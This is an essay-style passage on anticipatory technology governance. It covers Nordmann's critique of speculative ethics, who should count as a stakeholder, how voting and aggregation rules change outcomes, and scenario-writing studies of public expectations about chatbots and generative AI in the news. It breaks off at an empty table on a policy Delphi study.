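Guston accused Nordmann's side of being an "ethical ostrich that hides from the future to focus on the present", and warned that this could perpetuate present injustices. Nordmann answers that a vision of a better world can still guide action, and that he only denies that it is a half-formed future already on its way. In his view, their remaining disagreement is about freedom. Guston thinks that people exercise their freedom when they speculate about technology, whereas Nordmann fears that they give it up, because they start from what technology will or might do to them.

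The Arizona centre's own practice fits neither description exactly. Selin's *Negotiating Plausibility* describes NanoFutures, a project that developed plausible visions of life with nanotechnology, asked the public which they preferred, and used the answers to refine the visions. Participants could therefore change the visions, but they still worked with ones the organisers considered plausible, so Nordmann's worry about the label "plausible" applies here too.

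In *On the Hermeneutic Need for Future Anticipation* (2014), van der Burg defends anticipation as a way to interpret technologies. A technology that exists only as a research programme has little meaning for most people until they picture what it would be for. The philosopher Armin Grunwald also accepts speculation, provided people make clear what kind of knowledge it contains. He classes it as exploratory philosophy and denies that it can count as applied ethics.

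Much of this disagreement comes from different uses of the word "anticipation". Sergio Urueña distinguishes four modes of anticipation, and *Enacting anticipatory heuristics* (Urueña, 2023) uses them to examine how practitioners work. Muiderman's four approaches sort people by their view of the future and their aims, whereas Urueña's modes describe what people do with a particular picture of the future. Nordmann's objections apply more strongly to some of these modes than to others.

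| Mode | Use of a picture of the future | Part for stakeholders' values | Force of Nordmann's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Treat it as a forecast and plan for it | Say which forecast effects are harmful | Strong for transformed worlds, weak for present trends |
| Strategic | Make it a target and plan the steps to reach or avoid it | Choose the target | Fairly strong, since the plan may look like control |
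| Exploratory | Compare several imagined worlds | Show what people want and why | Weak, if nobody presents the worlds as forecasts |
| Critical-hermeneutic | Question the assumptions and interests behind it | Challenge promises made today | Very weak, since the promises already exist |

Advocates of anticipatory governance reject the predictive mode in principle and favour the last two modes. Nordmann also recommends interpreting and criticising today's visions, so he objects more to the word "anticipation" than to what its defenders say they do.

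Their practice is less reassuring. Most of the 17 exercises Urueña examined explored a technology's possible effects, while only five explicitly questioned its purposes. In some of those five, participants questioned purposes only within the organisers' existing projections, so they discussed how to promote the technology with fewer problems. Another began with citizens' own visions but did not examine whether advertising and official promises had shaped them. Seventeen cases are too few to describe the whole field, and Urueña does not claim otherwise, but they show that people can reject prediction in theory and still leave participants with a future that looks settled.

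### Which judgements survive the objection

Suppose the company that announced robot care for most frail people within fifteen years now asks the government for a research grant. Without deciding whether the forecast is true, citizens can ask whether they would want such a world, what problem it would solve, who would gain from it, and whether the money would do more good if it paid for human carers. Nordmann fully accepts judgements of this kind because the announcement and the grant belong to the present. He thinks citizens should ask whether they want the promised world even if they think it impossible.

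This supports more of anticipatory governance than his conclusions suggest, but it has limits. Ana's opinion of the robot depends on how often her daughter would still visit, and she cannot find that out by deciding what she wants. For a technology close to use, a consultation still needs forecasts, which should come from trials and from experience with similar devices. Nordmann does not object to forecasts that extend what people already know.

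People can also state their values as conditions, without making a prediction. Ana's condition is that the chance of losing visits must be below one half. The council can record each participant's conditions, run a trial, and show participants the results. It can then ask whether the conditions still express what they care about, since living with the robot may have changed their minds in ways that a single consultation before the purchase would miss.

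Stakeholders' values are much less reliable for judging a distant and transformed society. If 70 per cent of a panel says today that life with robot carers in 2070 would be bad, the council learns about the panel's present hopes and fears but not how people in 2070 will feel. It should not use the figure to justify an irreversible decision.

Solar geoengineering is the hardest case, because both action and inaction could have effects that last for generations. Even so, people can make some judgements about it without picturing a transformed world. Nordmann notes that people already assess the injection of particles into the upper atmosphere by extrapolating from volcanic eruptions, and that they worry about having to maintain the injections forever once they rely on them. People can use the values they hold now to judge whether to bind later generations to such a task.

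## Whose expectations and values should count, and how to combine them

A council that consults people about care robots could ask only those who would use them, or also their relatives, care workers, and every taxpayer who would help pay for them. This choice may determine the result before anyone has given an opinion. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, splits the problem into three questions: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them into one decision (aggregation).

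Some proposals would let AI systems learn their ethics from society. Baum argues that designers who hope to avoid ethical choices this way cannot, because somebody must decide before the process starts whom to ask, how to ask them and how to add up the answers. The same three questions arise whenever a group makes a decision. A group can vote on who gets a vote, as when men in the United States voted to enfranchise women, but someone must first decide who takes part in that vote.

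### Who has standing

According to the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, illustrate it with a novel by Neal Stephenson in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms, but only Americans could vote for a government that would stop him. Under the principle, everyone in the world should have a say.

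The political scientist Robert Dahl thought this was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he saw that it led to strange results. School policy and planning rules affect different people in the same city, so each decision would need its own electorate. People with more at stake might deserve more influence. Dahl also recalled a friend's half-serious suggestion that Latin Americans should vote in US elections, since the results affect them so much.

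People affected by a technology also do not always have a grievance. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* objects that arguments from the principle leave unclear what is wrong with being affected. A company that makes walking frames might lose half its sales to the care robot, yet few people would give it a vote on the robot's design. Fung and Gray report a related argument from the philosopher Laura Valentini, who lived in Britain but could not vote in the Brexit referendum. She thinks she deserved a say because she helped sustain the country's shared arrangements, not simply because the result affected her.

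It is also hard to say whom a decision will affect before it is made. For example, care workers lose their jobs if the council buys robots, but not otherwise. The political theorist Robert Goodin would therefore include everyone whom a decision might possibly affect, which can mean everybody in the world. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* calls this the only coherent reading, but adds that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of deciding who belongs to a group.

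The principle is more practical as a prompt for organisers to ask who might be harmed without having any way to object. Organisers can then give those people a hearing instead of a vote. Fung and Gray describe how the Gates Foundation gave about $100 million for AIDS treatment and care in Botswana. Deaths from AIDS fell, but infant and maternal mortality rose, and some critics argue that the programme's higher pay drew health workers away from primary care. If they are right, a consultation with AIDS patients alone would have left out the people the programme harmed.

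Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that power should be "proportional to individual stakes", where a stake is how much the decision affects a person's interests, regardless of how strongly they feel about it. They think equal votes show little respect for people with a great deal to lose, because others who hardly care can outvote them.

On the housing estate, each of the 100 residents whom the guards would stop loses 5 units, and each of the other 900 gains 2. Proportional voting would give each of the 100 two and a half times as many votes as each of the 900. They would still be outvoted by 900 to 250, and would win only if each stood to lose more than 18 units. Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow extra weight for people who are worse off, which would narrow the gap. Even so, proportional votes protect a minority only when its losses are very large, so they do not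 replace rights.

Someone also has to calculate the stakes. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss an alternative proposed by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, in which everyone has the same total voting power and divides it among decisions as they like. A care worker could use most of hers on the robots and none on the new swimming pool. This avoids an official calculation, but a person threatened by several decisions would have less voting power to use on each.

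Giving each citizen an equal vote is much simpler. The electoral roll already exists, and officials have to answer to the people on it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept equal votes where people's stakes are roughly equal, which they think is the case in general elections. Fung and Gray summarise objections from the philosopher Anna Stilz, who argues that a community with shared priorities may lose control of its own affairs if affected outsiders can overrule it. Citizenship is a reasonable starting point for a council that buys robots with local taxes, but a citizens' vote on solar geoengineering would leave out most of the people who would live under the altered climate.

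### Counting forecasts and counting values

The case for giving experts more influence depends on what they would influence. John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for educated people because he thought they understood the issues better and could judge them more impartially. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject his scheme, but Mill was partly right, because some people do forecast better than others.

Suppose a researcher has followed care robots in several hundred homes and puts the chance of fewer family visits at 0.6. Ana had guessed 0.8 and Ben 0.2. The council has good reason to use the researcher's figure for everyone, because it is probably more accurate. Ana and Ben would then score the original robot at 5 − 0.6 × 10 = −1, and Cho would score it at 5 − 0.6 × 4 = +2.6. The researcher has supplied the forecast, but Ana, Ben and Cho have still decided how much a lost visit matters. Even if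 the researcher thinks family visits are overrated, her record as a forecaster gives the council no reason to lower Ana's 10.

Baum makes a similar point about the wisdom of crowds. People who defend wide consultation on the grounds that it produces better results need a standard of "better" that does not come from the crowd. We can judge forecasts by what happens, but not values, so any reason to count Ana's values has to be something else, such as her right to a say.

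People without a degree can be good forecasters. Ana's daughter may know better than any researcher whether she would still come on Tuesdays. The council could therefore consult her for evidence even if it had decided that only users should choose the design.

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a form of government based on this division of labour. In Hanson's *Futarchy*, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and a policy becomes law when prices in betting markets clearly indicate that it would raise that measure. Some traders bet on welfare if the government adopts the policy, and others on welfare if it does not. The organisers cancel the bets on whichever option the government does not choose. Hanson points out that people who bet badly lose money and tend to stop, and that betting markets have predicted Hewlett-Packard's printer sales more accurately than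 the company's official forecasts.

A council could run a market like this on next year's family visits. It would work less well for the distant effects of a technology, since a bet on whether robots will have weakened families by 2070 would tie up money for decades. The council would also have to define a weakened family before trading began, and people who disagree about values would define it differently.

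### People not yet born

Many people who breathed fumes from leaded petrol were born decades after General Motors started selling it. *Democracy for the 21th Century* (2015) says democracy has a "presentist bias" because it reflects only the preferences of people who exist now. Baum thinks this could lead to extreme injustice. The Earth may stay habitable for a few billion years, so future people could vastly outnumber the living.

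Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation* that leaving out future people does not breach the all-affected principle, because we cannot affect people who live several generations from now. A familiar argument for this kind of conclusion is that large decisions change who meets whom, and therefore who is born. If a country had banned leaded petrol in 1925, different children would have been alive there in 1970, so perhaps no child who was actually born can say that the fuel made her worse off than she would otherwise have been.

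This relies on a narrow sense of "affect". The children of 1970, whoever they were, had lead in their blood, and an earlier government could have brought about a world in which children did not. Tännsjö may be right that the principle gives future people no claim to a vote, but decision-makers would still have reason to care what happens to them.

Since nobody can ask future people what they want, someone alive has to speak for them. Baum calls this measurement by proxy, and says it raises the questions of who should act as proxy and how to find out what the absent person would say. It is also hard to decide how many votes the proxies should get. They would outvote everyone alive if they had one vote for each future person, but would rarely change anything with one seat on a panel of 100. A power to delay irreversible decisions might suit them better than votes.

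Some values change faster than others, so a proxy can speak more confidently for future people's interest in health than for their views on family duties or dignity. Organisers can also ask some of the people who will be alive in 2070 directly, without a proxy. Today's ten-year-olds will be in their fifties by then, but most consultations leave children out.

### Whose futures reach the debate

Even living people who are entitled to a say may find that nobody discusses the future they want. In *On "not having a future"*, Sand (2019) argues that technology assessment has mostly studied the visions of a small group of highly educated, well-off men from the Northern Hemisphere. He suggests that everyone else might be said to "not have a future" in the debate.

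His main example is nanotechnology, the field around which anticipatory governance developed. Eric Drexler promoted a sweeping vision of it in the 1980s, when there was little nanotechnology to examine. Public debates, a government research programme and new academic journals followed, and scholars who wanted to ignore the speculation had to justify doing so.

Sand's other example comes from the historian Patrick McCray. In August 1977 the physicist Gerard O'Neill presented his plans for space colonies to about a thousand people at a museum in Los Angeles, at an event called Space Day. NASA representatives attended. Outside, laid-off workers held signs with slogans like "Jobs on Earth, Not in Space". Unlike O'Neill, the workers had no stage or powerful contacts.

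The two stories illustrate the imbalance but don't show how common it is, and Sand says he is more interested in conceptual distinctions than in historical accuracy. Attracting attention also doesn't guarantee control over what gets built, since nobody has built one of O'Neill's colonies. But Woodhouse and Sarewitz similarly observe that the people most engaged in debates on research policy come disproportionately from advantaged classes and powerful nations.

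Sand distinguishes several meanings of "not having a future". A person may lack the knowledge to anticipate what a technology will do, may have lost hope, may have no grand technological vision, or may have a vision that decision-makers ignore. The remedy depends on which of these is the problem. In *The Ethics of Invention*, Jasanoff (2016) stresses the lack of knowledge. She writes, in a passage Sand quotes, that most of the world's people "are in no position to anticipate for themselves" what new technology will bring them, and must trust the promises of outsiders who design it elsewhere. She regards this inequality of anticipation as an ethical and political problem in its own right. In an earlier essay, *New Modernities*, she argued that planners who leave history out of their scenarios have contributed to injustice in development projects.

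If Jasanoff is right, giving more people the means to imagine a technology's effects should help. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 studies that used scenarios to explore emerging computing technologies. It found that researchers used them partly to learn what stakeholders need and value, and partly to help marginalised groups imagine their own futures. A short story about life with a robot gives a person without technical training something concrete to accept, reject or rewrite.

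Sand supports such methods but sees a risk in them. The workers outside the museum already had a vision of the future, in which they had jobs. An organiser who offered to teach them to write scenarios about space colonies would be treating employment as a lesser kind of vision. Sand points to Stuttgart 21, a plan to rebuild Stuttgart's main railway station, which drew protests of up to 100,000 people. Many protesters cared more about the trees in the park than about any rival transport plan. The state's conservative government lost power to the Greens, but the project went ahead.

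He also defends a right to stay out of these exercises. People let banks invest their savings because they expect banks to do it better than they would, and they may reasonably leave technology to experts too. But organisers can only tell that someone has chosen to stay out if they invited that person.

Böhnert's *Whose future?* makes a similar criticism of the word "we" in writing on long-term governance, the management of problems such as nuclear waste that last for generations. Such writing discusses what "we" know and what "we" may lose as if humanity were a single actor. Yet for most Native Americans, the catastrophe that others place in the future has already happened. Böhnert also cites critics who say that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, has marginalised Indigenous knowledge and often included local communities only symbolically.

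Böhnert wants institutions to keep such disagreements visible instead of smoothing them over. This advice helps them decide whom to invite and how to write up what people say. It is less helpful to a government that has to choose where to bury its nuclear waste, because the decision binds everyone in the area whether or not they form a "we".

### How the method of asking changes the answer

Once organisers know whose views count, they have to find out what those views are, and different methods can give different answers for the same person. Ana may tell an interviewer that her daughter's visits matter more than anything else, then rent the robot every day because she dislikes asking for help, so her interview and her rental history would suggest different priorities. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her driving would speed,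 but it would save fuel if it followed what she said about how she ought to drive.

Baum cites a review of 41 studies that measured how much less people care about a gain or loss because it lies in the future. The annual discount rates ranged from −6 per cent to infinity. Some of the spread arose because the studies asked about different things, such as money and health, but much of it seems to come from their methods. Suppose a technology will cause £1 million of harm in 50 years. At a rate of −6 per cent, that harm counts as about £22 million today. At 5 per cent it counts as about £87,000, and at an infinite rate it counts as nothing. An official could therefore make the same technology look disastrous or harmless by choosing which study's rate to use.

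Some philosophers propose measuring what people would want if they were better informed and had thought longer. Baum doubts that this always gives better results. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful argument that it is wrong to have children, a view that would end humanity if everyone acted on it. Organisers would also have to choose between private reflection and group discussion, which can lead to groupthink. A sensible precaution is to use more than one method and report where the answers differ.

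### Agreement for different reasons

Even unanimous agreement may not mean much. Suppose the council considers a simpler robot that would give each user 3.4 units of independence, and consults only Ben and Cho.

| | Chance of fewer visits | Cost of fewer visits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.2 | 10 | 3.4 − 2 = +1.4 |
| Cho | 0.8 | 4 | 3.4 − 3.2 = +0.2 |
| Average forecast and average cost | 0.5 | 7 | 3.4 − 3.5 = −0.1 |

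Ben and Cho both want the robot. Ben expects his family to keep visiting, and Cho would mind less than he would if her family stopped. But if the council averages their forecasts and their values separately and then combines the two averages, it finds that the robot does slightly more harm than good.

Economists usually hold that society should follow a preference that all its members share, a rule they call the Pareto principle. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, rejects the rule for cases like this one, in which people agree on an option but disagree about both probabilities and values. He argues that a decision-maker who does not know the reasons for a shared preference is not bound by it. For example, all the members of a society may want a bridge without having considered how it will redirect trade. Mongin does not assume that anyone is irrational, and Ben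 and Cho both reason well from their own forecasts.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* proposes a narrower rule that society must follow a unanimous choice only when people share the beliefs behind it. Society can then consistently combine people's forecasts in one weighted sum and their values in another. However, *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that a variant of the Pareto principle can conflict with people's tastes even if they all accept the same range of probabilities, once they leave some comparisons undecided.

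The council should therefore settle the forecast first where it can. If a trial shows that the chance of losing visits is 0.8, Ben's score falls to −4.6 and the two no longer agree. If the chance is 0.2, both still want the robot, and the council can rely on their agreement with more confidence. A headline such as "90 per cent support care robots" doesn't give the council enough information to tell these situations apart.

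### Three voting rules and three winners

Disagreement also creates problems. Suppose 100 people rank three robot designs. A does everything, B leaves meals to relatives, and C only lifts people in and out of bed.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 25 | B | C | A |

If the design with the most first choices wins, the council buys A, which 60 of the 100 people rank last. If the two designs with the most first choices go to a run-off, B is eliminated and C beats A by 60 to 40. If the council compares the designs in pairs, B wins, because it beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35. Each rule selects a different robot, even though people hold the same views and report them honestly in all three cases.

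Now suppose the 35 people who prefer C are relatives and care workers, and the organisers exclude them as outsiders because they would not use the robot themselves.

| Voting rule | Winner among all 100 | Winner without the 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Most first choices | A | A, by 40 to 25 |
| Run-off between the top two | C | A, by 40 to 25 over B |
| Comparison in pairs | B | A, by 40 to 25 over both B and C |

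The choice of rule no longer matters, because A has a majority of first choices among the 65 who remain. In this example, who has standing matters more than how their views are aggregated, although with other rankings the exclusion might have changed nothing. A manufacturer that wanted to sell design A could get this result without changing anyone's opinion, by persuading the organisers that relatives and care workers were not stakeholders. Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* warns about this kind of manipulation, and recommends ethical standards for telling acceptable from unacceptable influence and institutions to enforce them.

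Comparing designs in pairs does not always produce a winner, though it may look like the fairest rule because it finds a design that a majority prefers to each alternative. If the 35 ranked A second instead of B, A would beat B by 75 to 25, B would beat C by 65 to 35, and C would beat A by 60 to 40. Each design would lose to one of the others, a problem that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

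Rankings also leave out how much people care. If each of the 40 would be 10 units better off with A than with B or C, and each of the other 60 at most 2 units worse off, A has a good claim to win even though it is the majority's last choice. To use this information, the council must compare one person's units with another's, and people have a reason to exaggerate. Baum adds that some people hold values they refuse to trade off against others. One participant may believe that no machine should ever wash a human being, while another believes that nobody may deny a disabled person such a machine. Adding up two values of infinite weight gives no answer, and any finite weight misrepresents the people who hold them.

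Brighouse and Fleurbaey describe another problem, which arises when people vote on issues one at a time. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cho each badly want a different extra feature on the robot and find the other two a slight nuisance. Each person would gain 3 units from their own feature and lose 1 unit from each of the others. In separate votes, every feature loses by two to one, so the robot has none of them. Yet each person would have been better off with all three features, by 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 unit.

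Giving people votes in proportion to their stakes would avoid this result, because each feature would then pass by 3 votes to 2. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a more general version. If each person's vote between two options carries a weight equal to the difference the choice makes to her, adding up the votes is the same as adding up gains and losses. The options then fall into a single order from best to worst, so Condorcet's circles cannot occur. They assume that someone has measured everyone's stakes correctly and that people vote according to their interests. These are strong assumptions for a technology that nobody has used yet.

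### Deliberating or leaving the disagreement open

Participants could also discuss the designs before ranking them, or instead of ranking them. Some of the 40 might learn from a care worker that meals are often the only reason a relative calls, and decide that they prefer B. Discussion can help even when it does not produce agreement. If everyone comes to see the designs as points on one scale, from more automation to less, and prefers whichever design is nearer to their own favourite point, then comparing the designs in pairs cannot produce a cycle. The original rankings of the 100 fit such a scale. The altered ones do not, because the 35 who want the least automation would rank the most automated design second.

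Marmor argues in *Authority, Equality and Democracy* that different principles of equality apply to deliberation and to decision. On the care-robot panel, for example, everyone might have one vote, but the people who would live with the robot might get more time to speak beforehand. Discussion can also make a panel look more united than it is, because of groupthink or because some people give way out of politeness without changing their values.

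If the disagreement remains, the organisers can report it instead of resolving it. Scholars of technology assessment call this "opening up", or widening the range of options under discussion, as opposed to "closing down", or narrowing it to a few. With the three designs, the engineers would learn from such a report that 60 people rank A last, that nobody ranks B last, and that most support for C comes from relatives and care workers, along with the reasons people gave. This is much more useful to an engineer than knowing only that A came first, and it keeps the organisers from determining the winner through their choice of rule for combining the rankings.

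But the council can buy only one robot. If the report doesn't recommend a design, whoever controls the budget will choose, and a manufacturer may well choose A because the 40 people who want it are the most likely customers. Leaving the disagreement open therefore suits a consultation meant to inform decision-makers. If stakeholders are meant to steer the choice, they also need a rule for reaching a decision, preferably one agreed before anyone knows which design it would select.

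## What people foresee and value when they are asked

To learn what people expect a technology to do to their lives and why they would mind, researchers have tried scenario writing, in which people write a short story about the technology's future effects. A council could use a poll to find out how many residents favour care robots, but not to learn these expectations and reasons. In *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) collected 106 stories about personal chatbots such as ChatGPT from people in the United States and asked the writers to explain the values behind them.

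### Stories about chatbots

The participants first read a page about what chatbots could do and four of their weaknesses: inaccuracy, privacy risks, bias and a poor grasp of context. Each then wrote a story of about 300 words, set five years ahead in their own society, with characters, a plot and a good or bad effect on users or society. Afterwards they explained in at least 50 words why that effect mattered to them and how it related to their idea of how the world should be. The work took 45 minutes on average and paid $9.75.

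The researchers recruited 135 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They discarded 15 stories that were off topic. Another 14 people withdrew when the researchers told them that a detection program had flagged their stories as the work of a language model. The researchers sorted the effects in the remaining 106 stories by whether they were desirable and whether they fell on individuals or society.

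| | Stories with desirable effects | Stories with undesirable effects |
|---|---|---|
| On individuals | 44.3% (47) | 37.7% (40) |
| On society | 4.7% (5) | 24.5% (26) |

Some stories appear in more than one cell. In the happier stories, chatbots helped characters learn faster, balance work with the rest of life, or get through depression. In the darker stories, characters lost their jobs, stopped thinking for themselves or drifted away from other people. The harms to society included mass unemployment, misinformation and the growing power of a few technology companies. A few writers raised concerns that nobody else did, such as a falling birth rate or people abandoning religion.

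Participants' explanations are often more informative than the plots. One participant objected that a person "can't be defined by their resume". A firm that makes software for screening job applicants could learn more from that remark than from a low approval score, because the remark shows what the software would have to leave to a human interviewer.

The story format may partly explain why so few people described benefits to society, since stories need characters and it is easier to show a chatbot cheering up one woman than benefiting a whole society. But the format should make harms to society about as hard to show as benefits, and participants described the harms five times as often. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. If the 106 participants had been a random sample of Americans, the true share describing benefits to society would probably be between 2 and 11 per cent, and the share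 describing harms to society between 17 and 34 per cent.

Kieslich and colleagues see a conundrum in these figures, because people expect chatbots to benefit them personally but harm society. They argue that people will therefore use chatbots, and that it is unclear who will deal with the harm. That may be right, but the study does not quite show it, because each participant wrote only one story. Someone who wrote about an encouraging chatbot may have had no fears for society, and someone who wrote about mass unemployment may not have wanted to use a chatbot. Asking every participant for one effect on themselves and one on society would have shown whether the same people expect both.

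The researchers also found that most participants worried less about chatbots malfunctioning than about people depending on them, or about companies and governments using them badly. All four weaknesses on the briefing page concerned the technology itself, so this is some evidence that the briefing did not determine the answers. The participants may have picked up other worries from the news, as the researchers suspect they did with job losses.

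A story still doesn't give a council a probability or a cost, both of which it had for Ana. The chatbot writers did not say how likely their stories were, or how much of one value they would give up for another.

### Differences between groups

White participants described undesirable effects in 30 of 51 stories (59 per cent), compared with 24 of 55 (44 per cent) for other participants. The researchers had not expected this, given how often AI systems have discriminated against people of colour. Participants who had at least sometimes experienced discrimination described desirable effects less often than those who rarely or never had (39 per cent compared with 51 per cent).

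These differences are only leads for further research. The researchers ran 18 tests, checking nine characteristics, including age, income and how often people used chatbots, against two outcomes. Only the difference by race in undesirable effects passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.033). If no real differences existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one of the 18 passing would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60 per cent. Neither statistical model was significant as a whole, and the researchers call the results exploratory because the sample was too small for this kind of analysis.

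The study's participants also wrote when general-purpose chatbots were still new, and people who have since used one every day may have different hopes and fears.

### What lay people add to expert lists

A year earlier, *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) had used the same method to study generative AI in the news. Its 119 participants, all living in the European Union, included 35 ordinary news consumers, 41 content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and 43 people who worked in information technology. The researchers asked only about harms, so the stories cannot show whether participants thought the technology would do more good than bad.

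The stories described fifty different harms. The most common were lower-quality journalism and economic pressure on the people who produce it. News consumers wrote most about personal well-being, content creators about the quality of news, and technology workers about security. All three groups wrote about job losses, misinformation and political polarisation. Several participants from Poland mentioned Russia's war against Ukraine, which a panel recruited in Portugal might not have done.

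The researchers compared these harms with experts' published lists of harms from language models and image generators. Participants and experts both identified misinformation, deliberate misuse and weak security. The researchers credit the participants with adding the economic position of people who work in the news and the moral choices they face because of it. In one story, a journalist has to choose between a fast tool that may be unreliable and doing slower research himself. No participant mentioned the environmental impact of running AI systems, which several expert lists include. This may be because the instructions had pointed participants towards the news.

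The addition is smaller than it first appears, because some of the expert lists that the researchers cite already had headings for automation or labour. The stories showed how the harm might come about. For example, a publisher cuts costs, journalists rely on the software to keep up, and nobody checks the articles. This is useful to an editor, who can make sure the articles are checked. But no experts wrote stories under the same instructions, so the comparison cannot show whether this detail came from lay people's knowledge or from the story format, which might bring it out in anyone.

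Participants also said whether their story would change if the law required labels on AI-generated content. Forty-four per cent of technology workers expected labels to be highly effective, compared with 39 per cent of news consumers and 34 per cent of content creators. Among content creators, 29 per cent thought labels would do nothing, about twice the share among consumers. Some doubters expected readers to ignore the labels, and others pointed out that people who spread false news on purpose would not attach them. A regulator could investigate both objections whether or not most people share them.

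Barnett and Diakopoulos (2022) measured more directly what extra people contribute in *Crowdsourcing Impacts*. They used short descriptions of 745 algorithms that American government bodies had adopted for purposes such as detecting fraud or assessing flood risk. Up to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated how likely each algorithm was to harm society and explained their rating. After using software to filter out poor explanations, the researchers sorted the remaining 2,560 into 21 topics with a statistical model and their own reading.

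| Reviewers per algorithm | Average number of topics raised |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 8.7 |

The second reviewer added two topics and the fifth added fewer than one, so an agency could learn a lot from a few people. Reviewers of an algorithm that selected factories for inspection pointed out that an unnecessary closure could leave workers without jobs or health insurance and damage their mental health. An official concerned with industrial safety could easily have missed these harms.

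The counts make the method look somewhat better than it is. Three of the 21 topics record only whether a reviewer thought the algorithm was good, bad or neither, and they account for roughly a fifth of the increase from one reviewer to five. Nobody checked whether the other concerns were sound, and Barnett and Diakopoulos concede that they may have found more comments rather than better ones.

They also compared the topics with an established list of six ethical concerns about algorithms. The reviewers clearly raised one, biased data, and touched on two others, unfair outcomes and inconclusive evidence. They missed algorithms too opaque to understand, changes to society as a whole, and the difficulty of tracing who is responsible when something goes wrong. But they had seen only brief descriptions, and nobody had asked them about responsibility.

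So lay participants missed some things experts list but supplied details experts might have overlooked. Neither study measures how many well-founded concerns lay people raise that a competent group of experts would miss. That number would be the best test of the substantive rationale for participation, Fiorino's argument that the public knows things experts do not.

### From mentions to priorities

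A later study by members of the same group gives a good reason not to treat the number of stories that mention an effect as a measure of how much people care about it. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) asked 40 Americans to read stories about harms from generative AI in the news and to propose who should do what about those harms. After merging duplicates and removing ideas that no policy could carry out, the researchers had 228 proposals for ten kinds of harm. Another 86 people then rated how much they agreed with each proposal and how urgent it was.

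| Who should act | Share of all proposals | Share of top five priorities for each harm |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 27% | 10% |
| Technology companies | 26% | 22% |
| News publishers | 21% | 36% |
| Schools | 9% | 18% |

The first group named government most often, but the second put few of government's tasks near the top. Bans and strict limits on AI were common suggestions but ended up near the bottom. Conversely, only one suggestion called for technology companies to get users' consent before training personalisation software on their data, yet raters gave it 6.24 out of 7 for agreement and ranked it among the most urgent measures for its kind of harm. Similarly, although writers chose to include benefits for society in only 4.7 per cent of the chatbot stories, Americans may still care about such benefits.

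The ratings have their own weakness, which is that raters did not have to choose between proposals. They could support both more fact-checkers and better lessons in schools. The average proposal scored 5.65 out of 7 for agreement, and raters called almost half of all proposals high priority. Dividing a fixed budget among the proposals would have revealed more about their value preferences. Raters did disagree sharply on one item, whether publishers should limit AI in journalism, even though they gave such a limit a high average priority.

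These figures can't be taken as the preferences of Americans or Europeans in general. All the scenario-writing and rating studies recruited people who do paid tasks online. Participants in the chatbot study had to be fluent in English, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not reach people with few digital skills. In the news study, 106 of the 119 participants were White and 84 had at least a bachelor's degree. Such samples can show that someone holds a concern, which is reason enough to investigate it, but not how common it is nationally.

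### Who writes the futures

GPT-4, a language model, wrote the stories that the 40 Americans read, because the researchers found that people's own stories tended to combine several harms. The ten harms came mostly from an earlier set of public ratings, but one of the researchers replaced three of them with harms that policy seemed better able to address. These choices are reasonable for a study of remedies, but they mean that the participants did not choose or describe the futures they responded to.

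Computing researchers who use scenarios often involve people without professional expertise in writing them. Barnett and colleagues reviewed 59 computing papers that used scenarios. People without professional expertise wrote the scenarios alone in 20 per cent of the papers and with experts in another 27 per cent. Experts wrote most of the rest. The review also grouped the papers by how much power participants had.

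| Level of participation | What participants could do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Rank or comment on what researchers had prepared | 21 |
| Include | Change the researchers' scenarios | 13 |
| Collaborate | Help to create the scenarios, with less authority than the researchers | 17 |
| Own | Design the process and control the outcome | 5 |

The remaining three papers involved only their authors. Experts alone wrote the scenarios in 19 of the 21 papers at the lowest level, while participants wrote their own in all five papers at the highest level. In one of those five, members of ovaHimba communities in Namibia and Angola walked through their surroundings together and discussed what technology they would like to have there.

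Papers that aimed to learn what stakeholders need and value, the most common aim, tended to use the lowest level of participation. That is a problem for anyone who wants values to steer development, because people who only rank prepared futures can hardly reject them all. The review covers ten years of papers in one English-language computing library, so planners and social scientists may do better or worse.

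Participants who write the story themselves do not have full control either. In the chatbot study, the researchers chose the technology and the date, asked for stories that were "creative, believable and plausible", and then grouped the effects that participants described. Participants who wanted a world with fewer chatbots could write about one, but they still had to write about chatbots.

### Likely futures and desired ones

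When people are asked to write a plausible story, it is unclear whether they expect the ending or hope for it. A policy Delphi distinguishes expectations from hopes. In an ordinary Delphi study, experts answer the same questionnaire in several rounds, see a summary of one another's answers, and usually move towards agreement. A policy Delphi uses similar rounds to bring out disagreements and policy options instead.

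In 2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues consulted 29 people about the future of AI regulation in Europe for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). The participants were policymakers, academics, staff of think tanks and campaign groups, and a few people from industry. In the first round, they rated several statements about the future on two five-point scales, one for how probable the outcome was and one for how desirable.

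| Statement | Likely or very likely | Desirable or very desirable |
|---|---|---|
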